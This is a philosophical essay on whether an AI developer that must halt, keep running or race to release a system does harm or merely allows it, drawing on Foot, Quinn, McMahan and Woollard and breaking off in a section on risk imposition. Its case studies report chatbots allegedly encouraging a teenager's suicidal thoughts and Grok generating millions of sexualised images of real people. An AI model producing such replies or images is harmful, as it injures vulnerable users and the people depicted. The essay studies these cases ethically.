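# Conflicting moral constraints when every option open to an AI developer does harm

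## What conflict may an AI developer face?

Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Most deontologists accept rules against killing, injuring or deceiving people. People can usually keep all of these rules by refraining from such acts, but the rules can conflict when refraining also hurts someone.

A company that develops AI could find that every option open to it does harm. Suppose some people have come to depend on a system it released, but keeping the system running also does people serious harm, and a competitor is about to release something more dangerous. The company can withdraw the system, keep it running, or rush out a stronger one to stay ahead of the competitor. Each option appears to harm somebody. The usual deontological way out of a conflict is to refrain from acting and let events take their course, but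 that seems unavailable here.

### Constraints and rights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts deontology, named after the Greek word for duty, with consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one that brings about the best state of affairs. For example, someone who has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday might learn that a second neighbour would benefit slightly more from the help. A deontologist can say that the person should keep the promise, while a simple consequentialist has to ask which visit would do more good.

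A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, and it holds even when treating one person that way would stop the same thing from happening to several others. For instance, an office worker may not open a colleague's private letters, even if that is the only way to stop a third person from opening the letters of two other colleagues. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the term for restrictions that don't stem from special relationships. A promise to a neighbour isn't a constraint in their sense because it binds only the person who made it, whereas the rule against opening the letters binds everyone. According to Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, a constraint on harming people is supposed to have priority, not just weight, so people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint.

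Consequentialists find it odd to refuse to open one letter when opening it would stop others from opening two. If opening letters is bad, two openings seem worse than one. Rawling, in *Deontology*, gives the harshest form of their objection, which is that refusing to break a rule once to stop others from breaking it many times comes down to a self-serving wish for clean hands.

Deontologists also disagree about when, if ever, a constraint gives way. An absolute constraint never does. Rawling's example is a ban on intentionally killing an innocent person that holds even if one such killing is the only way to prevent other people from committing many more. A moderate constraint, also called a threshold constraint, gives way when enough is at stake. Under a moderate constraint, killing an innocent person is ordinarily wrong but may be permissible, perhaps even required, if thousands will otherwise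 die. Rawling also explains the difference in terms of reasons. The reason not to kill is infinitely strong for the absolutist, while for the moderate it is finite but still stronger than the badness of the killing alone would explain. A moderate would let the office worker open the letter if it held the only clue to a missing child's whereabouts, whereas an absolutist about letters would not.

Moderate views are easier to believe when disaster threatens, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it should take a thousand lives to justify torturing an innocent person, rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Some moderates set a single threshold for all constraints and others let it rise with the gravity of the wrong, but neither group has an accepted method for finding the number. Any threshold also has odd results just below it. If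 one more life at risk would justify killing an innocent person to save the group, it might seem permissible to pull someone else into danger and then do the killing. And a threshold based on deaths that are certain to happen gives no guidance about a tiny chance of a great many deaths, which is the kind of risk that matters most in the AI case.

Constraints often go together with rights. On one view that Kamm mentions, they are individual rights, each of which gives other people a duty. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, calls this kind of right a claim-right and distinguishes it from a mere liberty. Two passengers who spot the last free seat on a train are both at liberty to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A passenger who has reserved a seat has a claim-right to it, so everyone else has a duty to leave it for her.

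Someone can have a very good reason to act against a right. Philosophers therefore distinguish an infringement, which is any act against a right, from a violation, which is an unjustified infringement. Both terms and the standard example come from *Self-Defense and Rights* (Thomson 1977). In the example, a child will die unless he gets some protein quickly, and the only way to feed him is to break into a freezer full of steak. The freezer's owner is away for the weekend and can't be reached. Most people think that the rescuer may break in.

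Thomson argues that the owner does have a right against this break-in, and not merely a right against *unjustified* break-ins or a right with a built-in exception for starving children. The rescuer has to pay for the steak and for the damage to the freezer, which would be hard to explain if the owner had no right against what he did. She also thinks that narrowing the right is circular, because we can find out what the narrower right covers only by first working out which acts are permissible, and then the right can't explain why they are permissible. So the rescuer infringes the owner's right but does not violate it. Feinberg gives a similar case, in which a backpacker survives a blizzard by smashing the window of a locked cabin, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture.

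Some philosophers reject this view. The one interviewed in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing* calls it the "infringement model" and thinks the debate it started has reached a kind of dead end. But if Thomson is right, her point about freezers also applies to companies, and a developer that harms people for a sufficient reason may still owe them something afterwards.

### How refusing to act usually settles a conflict

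Deontologists usually handle conflicts by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it, that is, failing to prevent it. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will all die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for a check-up, and he declines when the surgeon asks him to give up his organs. Everyone to whom Thomson put the case said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

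The answer is puzzling because operating would save five people and kill only one. A simple consequentialist would have to recommend it if the decision had no other effects. Thomson gives an explanation that she takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. The surgeon would kill one person by operating, whereas by refusing he would let five people die but kill nobody. The constraint against killing therefore applies only to operating, and his duty to give aid is weaker than that constraint. He faces no conflict between constraints, since he can keep all of them by leaving the young man alone.

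This claim is about how much it takes to justify an act, and need not imply anything about how bad the act is if it is unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's comparison with privacy. The police need less of a reason to enter a home without permission than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, Quinn thought that it takes more to override a person's right not to be harmed by others than her right to be protected by them. Someone who lets a person die for no good reason may still be as bad as a killer.

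Philosophers dispute how far Foot's explanation applies. In 1985 Thomson thought that a bystander may switch a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, even though he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. Kamm recounts that Thomson had changed her mind by 2008. So some cases in which the alternative to doing harm is allowing more of it are hard, though the surgeon's is not.

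But the distinction only gives an answer if one of the options stays on the allowing side. Kamm quotes a case from Thomson's 2008 article in which a driver's brakes fail with five people on the street ahead. He can steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. Or he can take his hands off the wheel, in which case he runs the five down. Taking one's hands off a wheel is about as close to doing nothing as a driver can get, and still he can't plausibly say that he merely let them die. Short of killing himself, he kills somebody else whatever he does. (Foot's own example, a tram driver who must run over either five people or one, works the same way.)

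The distinction between doing and allowing reduces conflicts of duty, but it doesn't eliminate them, because cases like the driver's remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, few think such limits on what counts as a person's own doing could remove conflict entirely. Feinberg argues that an absolute right, meaning one that grounds other people's duties in all possible circumstances, can never conflict unavoidably with another absolute right. Because rights do conflict, he finds it implausible that all of them are absolute.

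### An invented example

Is an AI developer more like the surgeon or the driver? Suppose a developer has a system in use and exactly three options.

HALT means withdrawing the system, which seriously harms 20 people who depend on the service. CONTINUE means keeping it running as it is, which seriously harms 100 people. RACE means releasing a stronger system early, which seriously harms 10 people and adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. RACE also prevents a rival's release, which would carry a two-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The certain harms are equally serious, and none is fatal. A catastrophe is the death or permanent disempowerment of all or most of humanity, and in this example it is everyone's death.

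| Option | People certainly harmed | Chance of catastrophe the developer imposes | Chance the rival imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 20 | none | 2 in a million |
| CONTINUE | 100 | none | 2 in a million |
| RACE | 10 | 1 in a million | none |

The expected number of deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that they will. RACE has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, so it carries 8,000 expected deaths. If the developer chooses HALT or CONTINUE, the rival's release has a two in a million chance of killing everyone, so it carries 16,000. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because there is no outcome in which 8,000 people die. Racing causes no catastrophe in 999,999 cases out of a million and kills everyone in the other.

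These figures are fictional, and the chance of catastrophe is deliberately low and not a forecast. If it were one in ten, RACE would carry 800 million expected deaths, and the certain harm to 10, 20 or 100 people would seem negligible beside them. A chance of one in a million still gives thousands of expected deaths, but readers can keep the people who are certain to be harmed in mind, and they can take the example seriously without being pessimistic about AI.

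On a simple consequentialist count, the developer should race, because RACE has the fewest people certain to be harmed and the fewest expected deaths. HALT ranks second because it harms 80 fewer people than CONTINUE and leaves the rival's risk unchanged.

A deontologist will look at the third column first. RACE is the only option under which the developer itself puts everyone alive at risk. Under HALT and CONTINUE the risk is larger, but someone else imposes it. It is a separate question whether exposing people to so small a chance of death breaks a constraint, and deontologists have only recently begun to ask how to treat acts that might break one.

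The second column also gives the number of people who come to serious harm, but not whether the developer does that harm or only allows it. If withdrawing the service merely allowed harm to the 20, then HALT would be like the surgeon declining to operate, and the same answer would apply. If HALT and the other two options all do harm, the developer is in the driver's position.

In that case, how the three options rank from least bad to worst is a separate question from whether any of them is permissible. Thomson remarks, about killings, that judgments about which acts are worse than others don't by themselves settle what a person may do, and the same is true here. An absolutist who recognises a constraint against each of the three acts seems unable to permit any of them, however they compare. A moderate might permit one, because halving a risk of 16,000 expected deaths might be enough to justify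 infringing a constraint, at least if expected deaths count in the way that certain ones do. But even the least bad option could be wrong, which would leave the developer in what philosophers call a genuine moral dilemma, a situation in which every option is wrong, all things considered.

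## Do halting and continuing do harm, or only allow it?

If halting only allows harm, the developer can halt without breaking a constraint, like the surgeon who declines to operate. But it isn't obvious that halting only allows harm, because someone has to switch the servers off. Continuing may look more like doing nothing, yet the company has to go on buying electricity and computing replies. In any case, whether someone moves is a poor guide to whether they do harm or only allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Jonathan Bennett's in which a man finds himself sitting on a patient's chest, and she will suffocate if he keeps still. He would be killing her by not moving. In another example, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save the lives of people in a remote village. He acts by phoning to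 stop the payment, but he seems only to have withheld help.

### Starting, sustaining and enabling harm

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Foot traces a harm back along the chain of events that led to it, which she calls a sequence. A coroner reports such a sequence when he says what somebody died of. If a man died of poison, whoever put the poison in his drink is the agent of his death.

Foot illustrates the idea with two rescues. In the first, rescuers are hurrying by jeep to save five people from drowning in the tide when they hear of another person in danger elsewhere. They may keep going and leave him to die. In the second, one person is trapped on the narrow road ahead, where only the jeep endangers him, and the rescuers can't reach the five without driving over him. They may not do that. In both cases, continuing would save five people and leave one dead, so the numbers can't explain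 the difference. Foot thinks people may sometimes let a fatal sequence continue if they didn't start it, but may not start one for the same benefit.

Across several papers, she came to distinguish four ways of being related to a harmful sequence of events. Starting one, or sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped, counts as doing harm. Enabling one by removing something that would have stopped it, or failing to step in, counts as allowing harm. She argues that the distinction matters because rights against interference are usually harder to override than rights to goods or services.

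To apply this to HALT, we need to know more about the 20. Suppose one of them, Ines, had panic attacks for years before the service existed. She used it every evening to talk herself through them, and without it they return so badly that she loses her job. The developer had no part in starting the attacks. Its service held them back, so withdrawing it enables them to return, and on Foot's account the developer only allows the harm.

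Karl, by contrast, was well when he signed up. He became attached to one of the service's companion characters and dropped his friends, and he breaks down when the character disappears. The service wasn't preventing a breakdown before he used it. His trouble began with the product, so the developer seems to have started the sequence that led to his breakdown.

On this view, how the developer ends the service shouldn't matter much. Foot remarks that turning off a respirator might be called killing but seems morally no different from allowing someone to die. She adds that a respirator that had to be turned on every morning would raise the same moral problems as the usual kind. A service that needs renewing each month is rather like the respirator that needs turning on each morning.

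Warren Quinn disagreed. He held that an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. Flipping the switch would then harm Ines, whereas letting the hosting contract run out would only allow her to come to harm. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, notes that Quinn thought his account might need amendments for withdrawals of aid but never explained them. Without them, a company could avoid breaking a constraint by waiting for a contract to expire. That is hard to believe, which counts in favour of Foot's way of treating withdrawal.

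### Withdrawing one's own aid

But removing a barrier can sometimes count as doing harm. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan examines what separates killing from letting die when someone takes away help or protection. In his best-known case, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts up a self-standing net to catch him. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die. Both remove the same barrier, so an account that treats all such removals alike gets one of the cases wrong.

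Under McMahan's test, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier and it either isn't working yet or needs more from them to keep working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one person may act on another's behalf, which explains why a second firefighter may move the net too.

The developer provided the service, and it is already working, so the answer depends on whether it needs anything more from the developer to keep running. An online service does, because every reply takes computing time and somebody has to repair and pay for the machines. Halting therefore only allows the harm to Ines. If the developer had instead sold her a program that ran on her own laptop and then disabled it remotely, disabling it would have done harm, because the program would have kept helping her without further help from the developer.

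Karl's case is harder because the developer helped to bring about his need. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu, 2005) quotes a further condition from McMahan's 1993 article: the agent must not be causally responsible for the person's needing help. McMahan says in a later book that this condition isn't strictly necessary. On this later view, if someone infects another person, keeps him alive by linking their bodies and then disconnects, he lets the other person die by disconnecting, but the earlier act of infecting him becomes a killing. If Karl's case is similar, halting only allows his breakdown, but it also completes a harm that the developer did when it encouraged him to depend on the character. The developer then can't claim to have harmed nobody on the grounds that halting only allows the breakdown.

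Persson and Savulescu think the whole test goes wrong. A life-support machine may run for days without anyone touching it, and McMahan still says that it needs more from the provider, because it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. They suspect that this means resources the provider may rightfully take back. If so, he has classified the withdrawal as letting die because it is permissible, and he can't then use the classification to explain *why* it is permissible. (Thomson made a similar complaint about rights narrowed to fit the right answers.)

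Persson and Savulescu's own proposal leaves ownership out. Roughly, we let something happen if it would also have happened had we made no decision about it. If nobody at the company decided anything, the service would keep running, at least for a while. By this test, switching it off causes both the harm to Ines and the harm to Karl. Persson and Savulescu don't conclude that switching it off is wrong, because they deny that the difference between causing harm and letting it happen matters morally. They find it absurd that this difference alone could leave someone free never to give aid but not free to withdraw it.

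In one of their cases that bears directly on Karl, doctors give a dying patient a drug to which his body adapts so completely that if they stop it, he will die of shock rather than of his disease. Persson and Savulescu say that the doctors would clearly cause his death, because stopping the drug creates a new cause of death. Karl's breakdown is new in the same way. They add that Kamm, whose account of withdrawing aid resembles McMahan's, accepts that such a death is a killing but gives it practically the same moral weight as letting the patient die by ending aid.

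Kamm's concession may not help the developer with Karl, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks letting die is easier to justify partly because the victim loses only what he would have had through the agent's help. That is all Ines loses, but Karl had friends before he had the service, and he gave them up while using it. In one sense he lost them months before the developer halted, and in another the loss only became serious when the character disappeared. I doubt that any of the accounts was meant to cover a harm spread over time like this.

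### Who owns the barrier?

Woollard defends part of McMahan's view against the simpler objection that the cases differ because the enemy at the burning building is malicious and the firefighter isn't. In both of her own cases, the agent needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If he takes his own net from under the jumper, he only refuses to let the jumper use it, but if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, he does harm, and she thinks he acts wrongly. So ownership makes a difference even when the agent isn't malicious.

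Woollard's explanation starts from Foot's idea of sequences. On this view, behaviour does harm when it is part of the sequence that leads to the harm, and only allows harm when it is a background condition for that sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks the absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but can be part of the sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim. She connects this with what makes a body or possession someone's own. Other people mustn't damage it or demand its use just because they need it more.

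The developer owns the servers, so halting looks like the man taking back his own net. But a customer who has paid for a year of service has a claim to the rest of it, and the developer can't treat that time as simply its own. A refund would return the money but wouldn't prevent the harm. Woollard's examples mostly concern nets, bodies and bank accounts, and it is less clear when a continuing service belongs to its user.

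Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a category of its own. Timothy Hall calls such cases denials of resources and thinks their morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. On their view, the developer would need a better reason to halt than to turn away new customers. Halting spares 100 people, which could be a good enough reason.

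### What do people lose when a service ends?

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o comes close to a real case of halting. Many people used the model through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and some had grown attached to its manner. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, some in the language of grief, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew the model again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

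The earlier case of Replika gives better evidence about what such changes do to people. Replika is an app that gives each user an artificial companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed the companions' capacity for erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the change as a natural experiment, an event that researchers study but didn't arrange. They found that the update led users to think their companion no longer had the same identity. Users who thought this were more likely to mourn and to value the new companion less than the original. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend.

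These findings make Karl's attachment believable, but they don't show how often losing a companion causes serious harm of the kind in the example, since people can mourn something without breaking down. Luka also changed its companions rather than switching them off. When it stopped offering one kind of conversation, it withdrew something it had itself provided. But if a previously affectionate companion rebuffed its user, the rebuff came from Luka's own system, and it would be odd to say Luka only allowed it.

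How people describe a withdrawal may also affect how they judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it to the same gamble. Someone who thinks of the service as already hers will see halting it as a loss, while the company may see it as ending a gift.

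Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing isn't just the distinction between losses and missed gains. Suppose a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and she can reach the hospital in time only by running over someone in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, but she still may not run that person over. So the experiment is a reason to be careful with words like "taking away", but it doesn't show that the distinction between doing and allowing is an illusion.

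### Does inviting reliance create a claim?

Perhaps Karl and Ines have a claim on the developer because it invited them to rely on its service. Such a claim could change how halting is classified, since a barrier may partly belong to someone who has a claim to it. Persson and Savulescu's remark about the freedom to withdraw aid counts against such a claim. If the developer was free never to launch the service, it seems free to end it.

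The problem with this argument is that people who rely on help can end up worse off than people who never had it. Quinn describes a helpful man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he has to rush off to save some friends before he can refuel it, and the neighbour dies of cold. Woollard agrees with Quinn that the man only allows the death. But if the man had persuaded the neighbour to cancel the fuel company's visits because he would always be there, he would owe the neighbour at least a phone call before leaving, and perhaps much more.

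Users' claim to notice before a service ends is much easier to defend than a claim to keep the service for ever. Notice gives people time to find other help and leaves the company free to close it. An unlimited claim would turn an invitation to try a product into a lifelong duty, which few companies could accept and few users would expect. The claim to notice is stronger if the company has promised it, as Altman did. The two weeks that OpenAI gave in 2026 were better than nothing, but short for anyone who had organised much of her life around GPT-4o.

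If users have a claim to notice, Woollard's account suggests that the service is partly theirs until a reasonable notice period has passed. Ending it before then might count as doing harm, while ending it afterwards would only allow harm to people like Ines. But the developer has to keep running the system during the notice period, and some of the 100 may be harmed in those weeks. A company could reduce the conflict by restricting the service to existing users or removing its most dangerous features, but HALT and CONTINUE don't include those options.

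### Keeping a harmful system running

Continuing is easier to classify. Foot says that it would be wrong to knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning were only a side effect. A developer that keeps a harmful system running is in much the same position. It may not want to hurt the 100, and the system may do a great deal of good, but the developer itself runs the process that causes the harm.

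A defender of the company might answer that it merely fails to stop something already under way. Quinn describes a case that fits this reply well. A man is riding a train to save some drowning people when he sees someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the man kills the person on the track, because the train's movement serves his purpose. In Quinn's view, he would not have killed the person if he had failed to stop the train for some unrelated reason and had not minded someone else stopping it.

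The developer is normally like the man who wants to arrive. It leaves the system on to serve its customers and earn their fees, and the system does both by producing the replies that cause the harm. The developer also maintains the machines and pays for the electricity, so Foot would say that it sustains the harmful sequence even if a different management started it. The answer is less clear on Persson and Savulescu's test, because the service would keep running for a while if nobody made any decision. During that time the developer might only be letting the harm happen, but it can't run a service for long without deciding to maintain it.

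Good effects on the same people don't change whether a harm is done or merely allowed. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, discusses a king who saves his queen from choking and stabs her in the thigh at the same moment. She is better off than if he had stayed away, but he has still stabbed her. Likewise, if a chatbot helped a user with his work and worsened his delusions, the help wouldn't turn the damage into something the company merely allowed.

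It also doesn't help the company that its customers could have come to the same harm elsewhere. Woollard considers an assassin, Sassan, who shoots a man just before a second assassin would have done so. The victim would have died at the same time from the same wounds, but Sassan still kills him, because his shot leads to the death. Similarly, if the developer's system gives someone ruinous advice, the developer doesn't merely allow the harm, even if another chatbot would have given the same advice.

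### Harm that users choose to do

Many harms from AI systems occur only when a user asks for them. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared nearly naked or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies. Five days later, it announced measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

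xAI did more than enable its users, although they chose the victims. In Foot's sense, enabling means removing an obstacle that was holding back a harmful sequence of events, and there was no picture to hold back until xAI's system made it. The company was more like a print shop that produces abusive posters to order than a firm that sells ink. The shop prints the poster, even though the customer decides what it will say and probably deserves more of the blame.

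The comparison is too lenient on xAI about scale, since a printer usually makes a few hundred posters at a time and Grok's images numbered in the millions. It is too harsh about knowledge, since a printer can read what it prints, whereas nobody at xAI looked at each request beforehand. But once the pattern was public, the company knew what sort of requests its system was fulfilling, and its later restrictions suggest that it could have prevented many of the images. These facts matter to whether xAI acted wrongly, but they don't settle whether it did the harm, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ease of prevention is one of several things that people confuse with the difference between doing and allowing.

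A company plays a smaller part in a harm when a user causes it later with a chatbot's answer. If a chatbot helps someone write a polite letter and he uses it months later in a fraud, the fraud is his and the company has at most supplied a means. None of Foot's four relations quite describes supplying a means. In a 2023 argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard says that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. This argument seems right for the fraud, but less necessary for the images, which came straight from the company's own computers.

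### Harm from the system's replies

Lawsuits against OpenAI allege more direct harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. In its answer to the Raine suit that month, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed misuse of the product and said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times.

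Whether OpenAI did harm or only allowed it depends on which of these allegations are true. Woollard describes a rock rolling down a tunnel that forks. A man is trapped in one branch, and the other is empty. Jones pushes the rock towards the trapped man. He didn't start the rockslide, and the rock might have gone that way without him, but he still kills the man. If a chatbot's replies pushed a suicidal person closer to death, OpenAI's system did something similar, even though he was suicidal before he used it. But if the replies only failed to talk him out of it, the company would at most have allowed his death, even if it had failed badly in its duty of care.

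The user's own choice matters here too, but differently than it does with Grok. Someone who requests a degrading picture of a stranger imposes the harm on somebody else and usually knows what he is doing. A teenager in crisis is himself the victim, and the replies may be affecting his judgment as he chooses. Foot admits that there are problems about sequences of events that would have been harmless but for special circumstances. Vulnerable users raise those problems, because a sentence that is harmless to most readers might be dangerous for a few.

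The GPT-4o case resembles the invented example. Some people mourned the model when OpenAI withdrew it, and some families blame it for deaths that occurred while it was running. OpenAI could offer its users newer models, so its choice was less stark than one between HALT and CONTINUE. But the company could plausibly expect some people to suffer if it withdrew the model and others if it didn't.

### Why should the victim care?

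All of this assumes that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that it matters in itself. Suppose Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. In one version, she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die unless she stops. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get to hospital only by driving over him. Most people think she may drive past Wilfred in the first case but may not drive over him in the second.

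Suppose that Wilfred cares only about whether he dies, so he would give up nothing he values to be allowed to die rather than be killed. Then the difference between killing and letting die isn't important to him, and it is hard to see how it could be important enough to oblige Maria to sacrifice her life on the bridge. A deontologist might say that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged. Carlsmith replies that this is circular, because the question was why killing Wilfred wrongs him when letting him die doesn't.

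The same doubt applies to the developer. The certain harms are equally serious, and Ines is unlikely to find hers lighter because it was allowed rather than done. McMahan himself took this doubt seriously. In a passage included in Pablo Stafforini's collection of quotations on doing and allowing, he asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the whole of the life that will be lost.

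Quinn replies that people need a say over what happens to them. If others may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, then his body belongs to the community, which may use it as it thinks best. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why *these* rights should come first, since people would still have a say over something if we gave priority to a different set of rights. Woollard's account of ownership is meant to answer this objection. On this account, Wilfred would die whether Maria drove over him or left him by the roadside, but the cases differ in what belongs to whom. Driving over him takes his life for her own use, whereas helping him would require her to give up what is hers.

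Kamm adds a case in which a trolley is heading towards five people and a bystander could turn it onto a different five. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, turning the trolley would be just as permissible as leaving it, yet it seems clear that he must not turn it.

I think these replies explain why people have reason to want such a rule, but they don't show that Wilfred should prefer one death to the other. Carlsmith could accept much of this. He argues against the idea that the distinction matters in itself, and he thinks there are ample practical grounds for keeping rules like it in most of everyday life. But if the grounds are practical, the rule may be less secure in a situation far from everyday life, such as when billions of people are at risk.

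Munthe (1999), in *The Morality of Interference*, attacks a different version of the distinction, on which we allow a harm if it would have happened even if we had never existed. A bystander who refuses to save a drowning swimmer can say that he would have died even if she had never existed. But she can only choose whether to save him, and Munthe thinks that an alternative nobody can choose has no bearing on how wrong her choice is. His point is a good warning to the developer, which can't now choose never to have launched the service. It is a weaker objection to Foot and Woollard, because they look at how the harm came about.

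Even if all the objections succeed, they don't favour continuing over halting, which harms fewer people.

### How the accounts classify the two options

| Account | HALT, for someone like Ines | HALT, for someone like Karl | CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows harm by enabling it | Probably does harm, because the sequence began with the product | Does harm by sustaining it |
| Quinn | Does harm if the developer switches the service off | Does harm if the developer switches the service off | Does harm |
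| McMahan | Allows harm, because the developer withdraws its own aid | Allows harm now, but may complete an earlier harm that it did | Outside his test, which concerns withdrawing aid |
| Woollard | Allows harm, unless users have a claim to the service | Probably does harm, if the product's design forms part of the sequence | Does harm |

The entries for CONTINUE apply to harm from the system's own operation, as in the fumes case, and are less certain when a user acts maliciously. For the Karl entries, I extended views developed for nets and respirators.

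If all 20 are like Ines, and the developer has given whatever notice it owes, Foot, McMahan and Woollard would all say that halting only allows harm. In that case the developer should halt, and it faces no conflict between constraints. A conflict arises only if some of the 20 are like Karl or have a claim that halting would infringe. Designing a product to be hard to leave makes both more likely.

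## Does a small chance of catastrophe wrong the people exposed to it?

RACE is certain to harm 10 people, and in that respect it resembles CONTINUE on a smaller scale. But it also gives each of the 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, though almost certainly none of them will be killed. Philosophers call it risk imposition when someone exposes people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If the developer chooses RACE and no catastrophe follows, has it wronged anyone besides the 10?

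Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun clicks, she sleeps on, and she never finds out. Maheshwari calls cases like this, where the danger never materialises, pure risking. Almost everyone would say that the man did something wrong. It is less obvious that he wronged *her*, since her life goes on just as it would have if he hadn't pulled the trigger.

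### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Thomson, who held that the owner of the freezer kept his right against the break-in, doubted that people have a right against risk as such. If Thomson was right, the man didn't infringe his neighbour's rights, because she has a right not to be shot and he didn't shoot her. He was reckless and willing to gamble with her life for nothing, but those are only faults in him. This view keeps infringements from multiplying. Everyone exposes other people to small risks all day, and if each exposure infringed a right, a commuter would infringe hundreds of rights on the way to work.

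The view has a strange result for RACE, though. By taking the risk, the developer infringes nobody's right in 999,999 cases out of a million and everybody's in the remaining case, when no one survives to complain or receive compensation. A defender can answer that running a serious chance of infringing a right is wrong even if the chance itself infringes nothing, but then the developer still has to know which chances are serious.

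Other philosophers accept a right against risk itself. As *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* reports, David McCarthy argued in 1996 that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they do no harm. Someone who takes this view can use Thomson's own distinction to say that the commuter infringes a great many very weak rights but violates none of them, because she has a good enough reason.

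John Oberdiek thinks that risks narrow people's options, and so reduce their autonomy, even if they never learn of the risks. If someone sets a trap on one of two paths across a field, a walker who happens to take the other path isn't hurt, but she has one safe path instead of two. This explanation fits the trap better than it fits RACE. Nobody can avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone by choosing differently, so RACE makes every option less safe, but only by one part in a million. It is hard to believe that this noticeably reduces anyone's autonomy.

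The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, is a real case on which these views conflict. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that some of the physicists could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found that ignition was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

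If only harm infringes a right, the possibility of ignition wronged nobody. If people also have a right against risk, the answer depends on whether risk is determined by the physical facts or by the evidence available at the time. Ignition was physically impossible, but the people in charge didn't know that. A right against risk could guide an AI developer only if it depended on the available evidence, because nobody will know the true chance of catastrophe before a release. By that standard, the test put everyone at risk.

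Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is worse when the act is riskier. A riskier act shows more disrespect for the victim and undermines his security more, because it shows that the killer was willing to harm him in all the other ways things might have gone. Lazar discusses killings that happen, but if security is part of what matters, it is hard to see why only the dead should have lacked it, since the sleeping neighbour was no safer than she would have been on a night when the gun went off.

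### Risks that people share

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, presumes that nobody may expose other people to risk, but he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social scheme of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another and everyone else, but nearly everybody benefits from roads, including people who don't drive but may one day need an ambulance.

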